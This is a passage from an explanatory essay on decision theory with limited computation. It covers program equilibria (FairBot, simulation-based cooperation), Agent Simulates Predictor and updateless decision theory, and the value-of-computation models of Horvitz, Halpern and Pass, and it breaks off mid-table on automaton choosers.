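The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true" for some statement *p*, then it can prove *p* itself. For example, a system that could prove this about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, could also prove the hypothesis. This is strange because it seems harmless to grant that whatever has a proof is true.

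The argument for the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then *p* is true."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one.
2. Combining this with S itself yields a proof of *p*.
3. By assumption, if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true. So *p* is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S has a proof, then *p* is true. That is exactly what S states, so they amount to a proof of S.
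5. Since S has a proof, *p* is true.

The system can carry out all five steps, which gives a proof of *p*. For FairBot, let *p* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If *p* has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *p* true. The system can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *p*. Each program's search finds the proof, and both programs cooperate.

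A real program has to stop searching at some point. If it looks only at proofs of up to *k* characters, a longer proof of *p* has no effect on what it does. The system can then prove only that if *p* has a proof of at most *k* characters, *p* is true. This is weaker than what Löb's theorem requires, so Critch had to prove a new version in which every step of the argument stays within a length limit. He shows that the bounded FairBot cooperates with its copy for every *k* above some threshold.

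The limit is ample because one general proof covers all large values of *k*. Applying it to a specific value roughly doubles its length and adds the digits of *k*. If the general proof took 10,000 characters, the version for *k* = 1,000,000 would take about 20,000, plus 20 binary digits for *k*. Critch does not calculate how large *k* must be.

He also proves that programs with different code can cooperate. Any two programs will do so if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, each allows longer proofs when the opponent's program is longer, and both limits on proof length are high enough. As long as the proof system proves only truths, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

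The method requires a great deal of computing because searching all texts of up to *k* characters takes exponential time, as in the problem from Gödel's letter. "Bounded" here means only that the search is finite. A program that knew Critch's argument could go straight to the right proof in this one case, but other opponents might require a search. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) add in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will do.

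Critch regards cooperation between FairBots as a challenge to causal decision theory. If two FairBots run in separate rooms, what one prints has no effect on what the other prints, so the theory seems to recommend defecting. He replies that it is logically impossible for one FairBot to defect while the other cooperates. A causal theorist can accept this and still endorse submitting FairBot, because the opponent reads the program before moving, and so the choice of program affects what the opponent does. The disagreement is only about a program that is already running and treats its own output as undecided.

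### Cooperating by simulation

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld showed how two programs can simulate each other without going on forever. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has probability ε of ending the chain. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs always cooperate.

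If ε is 0.05, the chain ends after 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average, counting the first. Half of all chains end within 14 runs, and about 0.6 per cent go beyond 100.

The outright cooperation gives a defector a small advantage. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects faces a cooperator 5 per cent of the time and gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 points on average. An opponent that cooperates with probability *q* averages 1.1 + 0.9*q* points, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. Cooperation remains the best response for any ε below one half. A smaller ε reduces the defector's advantage but makes the chains longer.

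| ε | Average number of runs | Points for a defector | Points for the program against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

This program is easy to write and works even if nobody understands the opponent's code. It also treats opponents the same way if they behave the same way, so differences in comments or programming language don't matter. But it has to run the opponent to the end, so it can't choose a move if the opponent never stops.

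Cooper and colleagues describe the chain of simulations as a repeated game played inside the programs. Each run is a round, the deepest run comes first, and the game ends with probability ε after every round. Oesterheld's program plays tit for tat in this game, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. However, it has access to only one earlier round, and some equilibria of repeated games depend on a longer memory.

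With three players, the number of simulations grows exponentially. A program that simulates both of the others with probability 0.95 starts 1.9 new runs on average, and each of these starts 1.9 more. After ten generations there are about 600 runs at once.

Simulating only one of the other players, chosen at random, limits the number of simulations, but it can hide who is to blame for a defection. In an example from the same paper, players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 points to everyone or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, player 2 gets 11. Player 1's punishment reduces this to 8, which is still better than cooperating. Player 2 does worse than by cooperating, with 5, only if player 3 also defects in response. But if player 1 simulates player 3 and sees a defection, it cannot tell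 whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it moves at once. If the count is 3, it removes numbers from the start of the sequence to simulate how all the players would act with counts of 0, 1 and 2, then responds to those three rounds of moves. Every simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process always ends. Player 1 can now see who defected first. With a shared sequence, simulation can produce any combination of payoffs that the players could reach together and that gives each of them more than they could secure alone.

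The process ends, but it can be slow. In a three-player game, a program that follows the recipe literally sets off 64 runs if its count is 3. If its count is 19, the average when ε is 0.05, it sets off about 270 billion. Many of these runs are repeats, so a program that stored the results would need only three runs for each earlier round, or 57 for a count of 19.

Without a shared source of randomness, the results are weaker. Cooper and colleagues' programs can still reach full cooperation in the example with players 1, 2 and 3, because each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the three players. In other games they achieve less than Tennenholtz's method of comparing texts can. The paper proves that a broad class of simulation-based programs has the same limitation, and leaves open exactly which equilibria these programs can reach.

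## Can more computing power leave a decision maker worse off?

If extra calculation is free, a faster computer can't leave someone who chooses alone worse off, because they can ignore the results and choose as they would have without them. That argument fails when another party's behaviour depends on what the chooser will be able to work out. In Newcomb's problem, being able to run the predictor's code can cost the chooser $999,000. In the program games, by contrast, players could cooperate because each could run or examine the other's code.

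### Agent Simulates Predictor

In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem now called Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP). The boxes and payoffs are the usual ones, but the agent is a program with enough computing power to simulate the predictor step by step. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, so it bases its prediction on which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power the agent has.

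Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Such an agent does not revise its probabilities when information arrives and then look for the best act. It looks for the best policy, a rule that gives an act for every input it might receive, and carries out that rule. In the standard Newcomb's problem it takes one box, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same rule. In ASP, the reasoning goes as follows:

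1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out what the prediction is.
2. The prediction is now a settled result for the agent, which gives it probability 1 whichever choice it considers.
3. Whatever the prediction is, two boxes are worth $1,000 more than one, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor knows that the agent follows UDT and can simulate it, so the predictor can work out steps 1 to 3 in outline. It leaves the opaque box empty.

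The agent ends up with $1,000. A program whose only instruction is "take one box" gets $1,000,000 from the same predictor.

An "updateless" agent, in this form of UDT, sets aside what it has observed but still uses what it has calculated. It treats the prediction it learned in step 1 as the result of a calculation, so it takes the prediction into account when it chooses. This puts it in the same position as Neal's game-show contestant, who deduced that the box was empty before she chose.

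Vladimir Slepnev made the argument precise in 2011. His agent goes through every proof of up to *M* characters and takes the act for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor goes through every proof of up to *N* characters, where *N* is much smaller than *M*, and fills the boxes according to any proof it finds about the agent's choice. It also has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. Let *X* be the amount in the opaque box. The predictor can reason like this:

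1. The agent has time to run the predictor, so it will prove what *X* is. It will therefore prove that one box pays *X* and that both pay *X* + $1,000.
2. Suppose it takes one box anyway. Then it must also have found a proof that one box pays more than *X* + $1,000.
3. If the agent does take one box, its proof system can confirm this by retracing the agent's search. The system would then prove both that the agent receives *X* and that it receives more than *X* + $1,000, which is a contradiction.
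4. The agent's system is consistent, by the extra axiom, so the agent takes both boxes.

This argument is short no matter how long the agent searches, so a weak predictor can find it. The agent may even be able to prove that relying on long proofs costs it the million, but Slepnev's algorithm has no instruction for ignoring a proof it has found.

The extra axiom gives the predictor an advantage that the agent cannot match, because if each system had an axiom stating that the other was consistent, both would be inconsistent, by a theorem of Gödel's. This raises the question of whether the agent does badly because it has too much computing power or because it has too few axioms. In a related model, the agent does well in one version and badly in another. The model uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong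 enough to prove that everything PA proves about numbers is true.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a length limit | PA proofs of any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent can prove that any forecast the predictor derives from PA is correct. It can also prove that the predictor will reach a forecast, because PA can retrace the agent's finite search. The agent therefore proves that the opaque box is full exactly when it takes one box, so it takes one box. In the second version, the agent can find out what the predictor put in the box, but PA cannot prove that ZFC's conclusions are true. The agent knows the forecast but has no proof that it will match the agent's choice. It takes both boxes, and the predictor foresees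 this.

One can defend the second agent because it has no proof that its predictor is reliable. But it proves that taking one box would pay nothing, even though an agent that predictably took one box would have found $1,000,000. The two versions also differ in both axioms and computing power, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the harm comes from each.

### Dividing ten dollars

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a bargaining game with the same feature. They credited it to Slepnev, but Dai later wrote that he could not find it in Slepnev's text and that, as far as he knew, he had come up with it himself. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

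The agent follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. She can't simulate the agent and knows only that it is very good at prediction. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and choose the number that earns it the most, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her, sees that she writes 9, and writes 1, which earns it $1. Any other number would earn it $0. Nine is the most she can safely claim, because if she wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to leave her the money.

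Her ignorance works like a commitment. She cannot adapt to the agent's number, so the agent adapts to hers. Her method isn't good in general, since two players who both use it will each write 9 and get nothing.

The agent could adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever it foresees. A human who understood this policy would write 5 as well, but one who has heard only that the agent predicts well will still write 9, and then both get nothing. If the chance that she takes the policy into account is *p*, holding out for 5 earns the agent 5*p* dollars on average, compared with $1 for giving in. Holding out is therefore better only if *p* is above 0.2, and the agent's computing power does not raise *p*. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) similarly argues that greater capabilities help advanced AI systems with problems in the natural world but are not guaranteed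 to remove bargaining problems, because no agent can count on its own policy to determine how the other responds.

### A version of UDT that provably takes one box

Slepnev also built a model in which a UDT agent solves the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and it helps to explain what is different about ASP. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov, the world is a program that contains the agent as a part. The world program calls the agent once to fill the boxes and once to make the choice. The agent has the text of both programs, and uses a halting oracle to find out whether a statement has a proof in some formal system such as PA. It follows three rules:

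1. If the system proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each act such that the system proves "if the agent takes this act, it receives this payoff".
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

The first rule deals with a problem about acts the agent will not take, though the rule looks perverse. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent is going to take both boxes, then "if it takes one box, it receives $42" and "if it takes one box, it receives nothing" are both true. A system that could work out the agent's choice could prove both. An agent that found the proof of the second statement might take both boxes because of it, which would make the statement true.

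In Newcomb's problem, the proof system can prove from the text of the world program that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, because both calls to the agent return the same answer. Suppose the system also proved that taking one box pays $42. One box can't pay both $1,000,000 and $42, so the system could prove that the agent does not take one box. By rule 1, the agent would then take one box, which would make the proved statement false. So if the system proves only truths, the agent finds only the two correct payoffs and takes one box.

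The proof depends on the oracle, which prevents the system from proving the agent's choice in advance. If the agent is instead an ordinary program that stops, the system can always prove what it chooses with a long enough proof that traces the program's steps. Such a program could look only at proofs up to some length, but that length would be arbitrary, and Slepnev could find nothing in the world program to determine it. With no limit and no oracle, the agent has to act on the proofs it finds first, and a misleading one may come before the right one.

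Even an oracle does not help in ASP. The prediction is the output of a separate, fairly short program rather than a call to the agent. The formal system can trace that program and prove how much is in the opaque box, so the agent finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. A commenter on Slepnev's post therefore classes ASP among the slightly "unfair" problems that the theory had no good account of.

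### Is it a fair test?

For any decision theory, someone can invent a problem that penalises people for following it. For example, a mind reader might pay $1,000,000 to everyone who rejects the theory. Doing badly in such a problem isn't evidence against the theory, so defenders of updateless decision theory (UDT) would like to know whether the Agent Simulates Predictor problem (ASP) is of this kind.

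Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed an informal test of whether a problem is fair in their 2017 paper on functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its own decision procedure. A problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to whether people take one box, not to their reasons. If the predictor scanned people's brains and left the box empty for all followers of causal decision theory, it would be unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the test is incomplete. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the agent is bound to lose, while followers of other theories may escape.

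In 2019 Chris Leong argued that ASP fails the test, because the predictor can forecast an agent only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. Three agents illustrate the problem, assuming the predictor leaves the box empty when it cannot reach a forecast.

| Agent | What the predictor can establish | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box without calculating | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Runs the predictor, then takes the better option | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |
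| Takes one box after a long calculation that the predictor can't follow | Nothing | $0 |

The predictor correctly foresees that the second agent will take both boxes, just as Newcomb's predictor would. This case alone would make ASP seem fair, but the first and third agents make the same choice and get very different payoffs purely because they arrive at it differently. Leong's doubt is therefore well founded for agents the predictor cannot follow, but the predictor can follow the agent that loses in Drescher's story.

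Slepnev replied that he had three roughly equivalent definitions of fairness, one for single-player games that unfold as a tree of choices, one for programs with a halting oracle, and one for formulas of provability logic, the logic of what a formal system can prove. He had not been able to define it for ordinary programs. ASP does not translate into any of the three settings and seemed unfair to him in spirit, but he regarded the question as open.

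Jessica Taylor disagreed. She imagined a long series of ASP problems in which the agent and the predictor both have a record of all the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. If the agent sticks to a policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's code. Only the policy then affects the payoffs, so the problem is fair. This removes the difference between the first and third agents in the table by giving the predictor a record to learn from, which Drescher's predictor does not have.

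Dai saw no point in a definition of fairness that excludes ASP. He counted a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem, and ASP is a simplified form of bargaining. It also did not seem impossible to him. Leong answered that real life can be unfair, and that he expected any theory that did well on ASP to do badly elsewhere. Dai replied that an agent could identify the kind of problem it faces and then apply whichever of two theories handles it. This combination would itself be a decision theory, and would do well on both kinds of problem. His argument works only if the agent can recognize ASP without first working out the prediction, and if the predictor can foresee which theory the agent will select. Both conditions concern the order of the agent's calculations.

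### Deciding before one knows too much

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turns this into a method. The agent has *n* steps of computing time and uses a logical inductor to form beliefs. After a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*), the agent pauses and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the agent's final beliefs and returns an act. The agent then finishes its calculations and does what the policy prescribes.

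Suppose the agent has a million steps and the predictor has a thousand. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor has time to reproduce the choice. The agent has not yet worked out the prediction then, and it can correctly believe that the prediction will depend on its policy. If the predictor puts in $1,000,000 times its probability that the agent will take one box, always taking one box is the best policy. If it puts in the full million whenever that probability is at least 95 per cent, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes almost 5 per cent of the time, for an average of nearly $1,000,050.

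Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how early to choose. In one of his examples, *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of *n*. For a million steps, that is about 20, which is too few to form a sensible belief about anything. His results concern what happens as *n* grows without limit, so they don't show that any particular agent will choose well. Waiting longer improves the beliefs behind the policy, but makes it more likely that the agent has already worked out the prediction.

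Later, in the comments on the post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but leave more of the decision to a stage that knows very little. He argued that no rule can get the balance right in every case, because an agent would already have to know which information to avoid. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what an agent should disregard.

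The method also appears to fail on a puzzle called Troll Bridge, for a different reason. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put. Occasionally it tries an act at random to learn what happens. If it crosses as one of these experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Crossing deliberately is safe, but the agent can reason as follows. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields 0. Then the agent will not cross deliberately, so if it crosses, it must be experimenting, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, crossing does yield 0. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, such a proof exists, so the agent never crosses except as an experiment.

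Choosing the policy earlier only delays this, because any early stage that keeps growing will eventually be long enough to find the proof. Demski presented the argument as a sketch that he had not checked in detail, and Paul Christiano said in a comment that he doubted it works.

### Learning from many rounds

An agent might also learn from experience to take one box. Suppose it plays repeatedly against a predictor that expects it to do whatever it did last time. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round. The agent should therefore take one box unless it values the next round less than a thousandth as much as the present one.

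An agent that cares so little about the future will take both boxes, and one can argue that it is getting what it wants. But if the predictor is good enough to be right in the first round, even this agent would do better if it were the sort of agent that predictably takes one box. Repeating the game doesn't help this agent, and it doesn't help any agent in a round known to be the last. If the predictor reasons about the last round and leaves the box it controls empty, the choice in the round before no longer affects what happens later, so the agent takes both boxes there too. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier round.

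Learning can go wrong even when there are plenty of rounds. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent that learns by random experiments will miss a large reward for being predictable, because a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent can't foresee the experiments. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability that the agent takes only that box. If the agent does so 99 per cent of the time, the box holds $990,000 in every round. When the agent takes both boxes as an experiment, it gets $991,000, so it learns that two boxes pay better and starts taking both more often. Once it takes one box only 1 per cent of the time, the opaque box holds $10,000, and the agent usually leaves with $11,000. In its experiments, taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more than taking one.

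A learner would avoid this if it also considered the consequences of the programs it runs. Suppose that before each round the predictor tries to simulate the agent, and succeeds unless the agent runs a program that takes too much computing power. An agent that treats its own computations as acts can come to believe that the opaque box is full whenever it avoids such demanding programs and takes one box. It will then learn not to use its extra computing power. It needs enough rounds to learn this, so the method doesn't help an agent that plays only once.

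Taylor's series of related problems is meant to supply the missing experience by letting the agent and predictor learn from smaller cases that they work out themselves. But it is hard to decide which cases belong in the series. Two agents might place the same problem in different series, one where the predictor's forecasts track the agent's policy and one where they don't. According to Demski, one advantage of choosing policies early is that the agent doesn't need such an arbitrary series.

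### Ignoring what one has calculated

A more ambitious remedy is to make an agent updateless about mathematics as well as about what it observes. The test case is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $1. On heads, it pays the agent $2 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50, so a UDT agent pays even when it sees that the coin has landed tails.

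In a variant, a distant binary digit of π replaces the coin. An agent that has worked out the digit knows that the digit could not have been different. To keep paying, it would have to give weight to a world in which π has another value, just as an agent in ASP would have to give weight to a prediction that it has already ruled out by calculation. An agent using Demski's method pays if the digit is too hard to work out at the early stage when it chooses its policy. For easier digits, it would have to choose even earlier, when it knows less about everything else.

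*Two Major Obstacles* explains why nobody knew how to do better. Suppose an agent knows a secret bit that a far more powerful predictor does not. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor forecasts that it would have taken $5 if the bit had been 0. An agent that decides after learning the bit always takes $10. If the bit is 1, the agent can't change what it would have done had the bit been 0, and if the bit is 0, there is no reward to win. But a policy of taking $5 when the bit is 0 and $10 when it is 1 earns an average of ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = $57.50. Poker players do something similar when they play a weak hand as they would a strong one.

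A Bayesian agent can find the better policy by going back to the probabilities it had before it learned the bit. A logical inductor can't do this because its early beliefs are not a set of probabilities over complete mathematical possibilities.

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post that describes its ideas as uncertain, questions whether the goal makes sense. Suppose the relevant digit of π is really 1. To find out whether the agent would pay if it were 0, the predictor has to run the agent with some of its calculations altered. But the agent may compute the digit in many ways, some heavily disguised, and the predictor may not find them all. If it alters every calculation, the simulated agent concludes that the digit is 0 and refuses to pay. If it misses some, the simulated agent still believes the digit is 1, realises it must be in a simulation, and pays. Two agents with the same intentions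 can therefore receive different rewards because of details in their code. The post concludes that the π version is an unfair problem, and that what matters is how an agent can influence the predictor's computation, since there is no world in which π is different.

The post also shows that an agent shouldn't simply avoid information. Suppose the agent in the coin example may first look at a signal that is equally likely to favour heads or tails. The chance of heads is 75 per cent if the signal favours heads and 25 per cent if it favours tails. Paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25 when the signal favours heads and 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25 when it favours tails. An agent that looks, and commits to paying only if the signal favours heads, makes $0.625 on average, compared with $0.50 for an agent that always pays.

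Looking helps because the predictor keeps the signal the same when it considers how the agent would have acted if the coin had landed the other way. If the predictor changed the signal along with the coin, the agent would do better to choose its policy before looking. On this account, an agent should learn everything the predictor holds fixed, then choose its policy before learning the rest. To apply that advice in ASP, the agent has to recognise that it should postpone the calculation that reveals the prediction, while it still has little idea what its calculations will show.

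## Can the cost of thinking be made part of the decision?

Most people who skip a calculation do so because it costs too much, not because the result might lead them into a worse choice. Suppose a bet pays $100 for naming a remote digit of π. A guess is right one time in ten, so guessing is worth $10. Computing the digit wins the $100 for certain but costs *c*, so it is worth $100 − *c*. Computing is better only if *c* is below $90. This looks like the theory Savage asked for, since it treats the computation as one more act with a cost.

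But the bettor may not know *c*. Suppose the computation will cost either $20 or $200, with equal probability. The average cost is $110, so always finishing the computation is worth −$10, which is less than guessing is worth. A better plan is to spend $20 and then guess if the digit has not appeared. Half the time the digit appears and the bettor earns $80. The other half, the bettor guesses and earns an average of $10 − $20 = −$10, so the plan is worth $35. The list of acts therefore has to include plans for when to give up.

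Time spent computing also has to be converted into a loss of utility. Computer scientists often compare methods by running time alone, but Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, notes that the utility of a conclusion depends on many other things, such as when it arrives and how reliable it is. An hour of computing may barely reduce utility if the bettor can wait, but may reduce it a great deal if the offer is about to expire.

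The value of a calculation is also uncertain before anyone has done it. Suppose a ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the digit is 7. Without computing, the ticket is worth 10 − 30 = −$20, so the bettor should decline it. Computing changes that choice only if the digit turns out to be 7, which has a probability of one in ten and brings a gain of $70. The computation is therefore worth $7, however much work it takes. (These sums assume that someone who has not computed the digit may give each possibility a probability of one in ten.)

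### Good's two kinds of rationality

I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory and ignores the cost of thought, from type II rationality, which counts that cost. A type I bettor has to name the correct digit of π whatever the computation costs, while a type II bettor guesses if that cost, *c*, is above $90.

In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz credits Good with the earliest explicit attempt to bring the cost of inference into the theory of rational choice. Horvitz argues that when time is short, a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, so even a strict Bayesian has reason to use it. Besides delay, he counts what a physician may lose by using a medical program whose reasoning is too obscure to follow.

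This way of thinking suits algorithms that produce a usable answer early and improve it as they run. A partly sorted file can be useful, and so can a probability known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Complexity theory normally ignores the value of such unfinished results because it measures the time an algorithm takes to finish.

### The expected value of computation

To apply type II rationality, one has to put a value on a piece of thinking in advance. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the expected value of computation (EVC) as the net change in utility to expect from spending a given amount of time or memory on further reasoning. If benefits and costs simply add up,

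EVC = (expected utility of acting after the computation − expected utility of acting now) − cost of the computation.

An agent should stop computing and act when no further amount of computation has a positive EVC.

Their project, Protos, applied this to decisions in intensive care. In one example, a 75-year-old woman suddenly has difficulty breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator, and the value of treatment falls with every minute of delay. If she is only in mild distress, a ventilator may do harm, because patients with severe lung disease can take a long time to come off it and may catch pneumonia. Ventilation is the right choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. A program computes that probability from a Bayesian network, using an algorithm that sets upper and lower bounds and narrows them as it runs.

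With the utilities from the earlier example of a doctor, treating is better if the probability of illness is above 0.4. Suppose the program has computed only that the final probability will be between 0.2 and 0.8, with all values in that range equally likely. Their average is 0.5, so an immediate recommendation would be to treat. But there is a one in three chance that the final probability will be below 0.4, in which case not treating would be better by 1 unit of utility on average. Finishing the computation is therefore worth a third of a unit, and the program should go on only if the delay would lose less utility than that. If the bounds were 0.45 and 0.8, no result could change the recommendation, so more computing would be worth nothing.

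Horvitz and colleagues tested the bounding algorithm on a 37-variable network describing patients in intensive care. On a 17 MHz computer, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds in a typical case, reaching about 0.25 after 72 seconds. One way of dividing the network produced 144 subproblems that took 12 seconds each, so a complete calculation would have taken nearly half an hour. With sample utilities, the estimate could cross the treatment threshold long before then, and most of the value of a complete calculation was available early. Horvitz and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

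Calculating the EVC also takes time. The exact calculation averages over all the beliefs the program might hold at each later moment, weighted by their probabilities. Protos simplified this by assuming that every value between the bounds was equally likely and that the bounds would narrow at a known rate. Horvitz and colleagues also suggested that a machine could analyze the speed of its own algorithms when idle and store the results. These measures make the EVC fast enough to calculate in practice, but the program then stops at a reasonable moment that may not be the best one.

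### Paying for a program

Protos starts with a medical decision and calculates how long to think about it. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, treat the choice of a program as the decision. In their model, the chooser picks a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program. The machine receives an input *t*, which represents the chooser's initial information, and outputs an act. The payoff depends on the act and also on the machine's complexity, which can stand for its running time, its use of memory, its length, or how hard it is to think of. The expected utility of a machine *M* is

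EU(*M*) = sum over states *s* and inputs *t* of P(*s*, *t*) × U(*s*, *t*, output of *M*, complexity of *M*).

In Halpern and Pass's main example, a person receives a whole number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. They expect many people to pass on all but simple numbers. For someone who values every dollar equally, the best policy depends on where the number comes from. About 3.7 per cent of the whole numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so always answering "not prime" for numbers drawn at random from that range earns about $925 on average, without any computing. If primes and other numbers are equally likely, the same answer earns nothing on average, and passing is better. A quick test is then worth running if it is accurate enough to justify the time it takes.

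The example also shows why it matters whether the person picks the machine before or after seeing the number. Someone who picks afterwards needs only a machine that prints the right answer, but may not know which answer is right. Halpern and Pass represent this ignorance with mathematically impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime or a machine stops sooner than it really does. The chooser assigns probabilities to these states and averages over them like any others.

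With these states, one can calculate the value of help with a computation. In ordinary decision theory, the value of information is the rise in expected utility from learning something before choosing. Suppose a safe contains a secret number from 1 to 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, and somebody offers to reveal the first 20. They reveal nothing about the secret number, so by the ordinary calculation they are worth nothing. But they cut the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. Without them, a person with time for 2²⁰ attempts has a one in 2²⁰ chance of opening the safe, which is worth about 95 cents. With them, the person is certain to open it. Halpern and Pass call the difference in expected value the value of computational information. The same formula gives the value of a better algorithm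 or a faster computer.

A decision theory that accounts for computation can also give the value of a conversation. Suppose someone will win $100 for guessing a number from 1 to 100. Without help, they can expect $1. With answers to seven yes-or-no questions, they can find the number by repeated halving, so the conversation is worth $99. Now suppose the informant first sends the product of two large primes and will reveal the number only if the guesser finds its factors. The guesser can still get the number in principle, but if factoring is as hard as specialists believe, the conversation is worth almost nothing.

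Halpern and Pass use the model to explain some apparently irrational behaviour. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, each report about it is right 70 per cent of the time, a correct verdict is worth 1, and reading each report subtracts 0.02 from the total. The majority of five reports is right 83.7 per cent of the time, which gives a net value of 0.737. The majority of seven is right 87.4 per cent of the time, but the net value falls to 0.734. Someone who fixes the number of reports in advance should therefore read five and ignore the rest. Psychologists who observed this person would conclude that he or she gave early evidence too much weight. Similarly, an employee with an acceptable health plan may keep it because studying the alternatives would take too long.

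These explanations depend on the costs the modeller assumes. Since "complexity" can measure almost anything, a modeller can usually find a cost that makes a given behaviour optimal, so the explanation means little without independent evidence of what thinking costs. The model also assumes that the chooser already has a probability for statements such as "this machine will halt within 10,000 steps". Halpern and Pass acknowledge that working out such probabilities takes computation too.

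### Limiting the machine

A theory can instead limit what the chooser's machine can do and impose no penalty for computing within that limit. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) review both approaches in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*. They represent a limited chooser as a finite automaton, the same kind of machine that plays tit for tat.

Their starting point is a 2002 paper by Andrea Wilson about a chooser who, like a juror, receives a series of signals and must eventually give a verdict. An automaton with *N* states cannot keep a count of every kind of evidence, as a juror with unlimited memory would. Wilson found that if the evidence usually continues for a long time, the best automaton arranges its states in a line from "convinced of innocence" to "convinced of guilt". It reacts only to the strongest signal for each side, and it very rarely leaves either end.

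Two such jurors can hear the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose each has five states, numbered from 0 (innocent) to 4 (guilty), and one starts in state 1 and the other in state 2. The early evidence favours innocence, so they move to states 0 and 1. When the later evidence points to guilt, the juror in state 1 moves up to state 4, while the other stays in state 0. The order of the evidence would make no difference to a juror with unlimited memory.

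Halpern and colleagues extended this to a changing world. In each round, the chooser takes either a safe act, with a payoff of 0, or a risky act, with a payoff of 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. The times change with probability 0.001 per round. The chooser never sees the payoffs, and gets one of four signals only after taking the risky act.

| Signal | Probability in good times | Probability in bad times | Automaton's response |
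|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Move up one state |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Stay |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Stay |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Move down one state |

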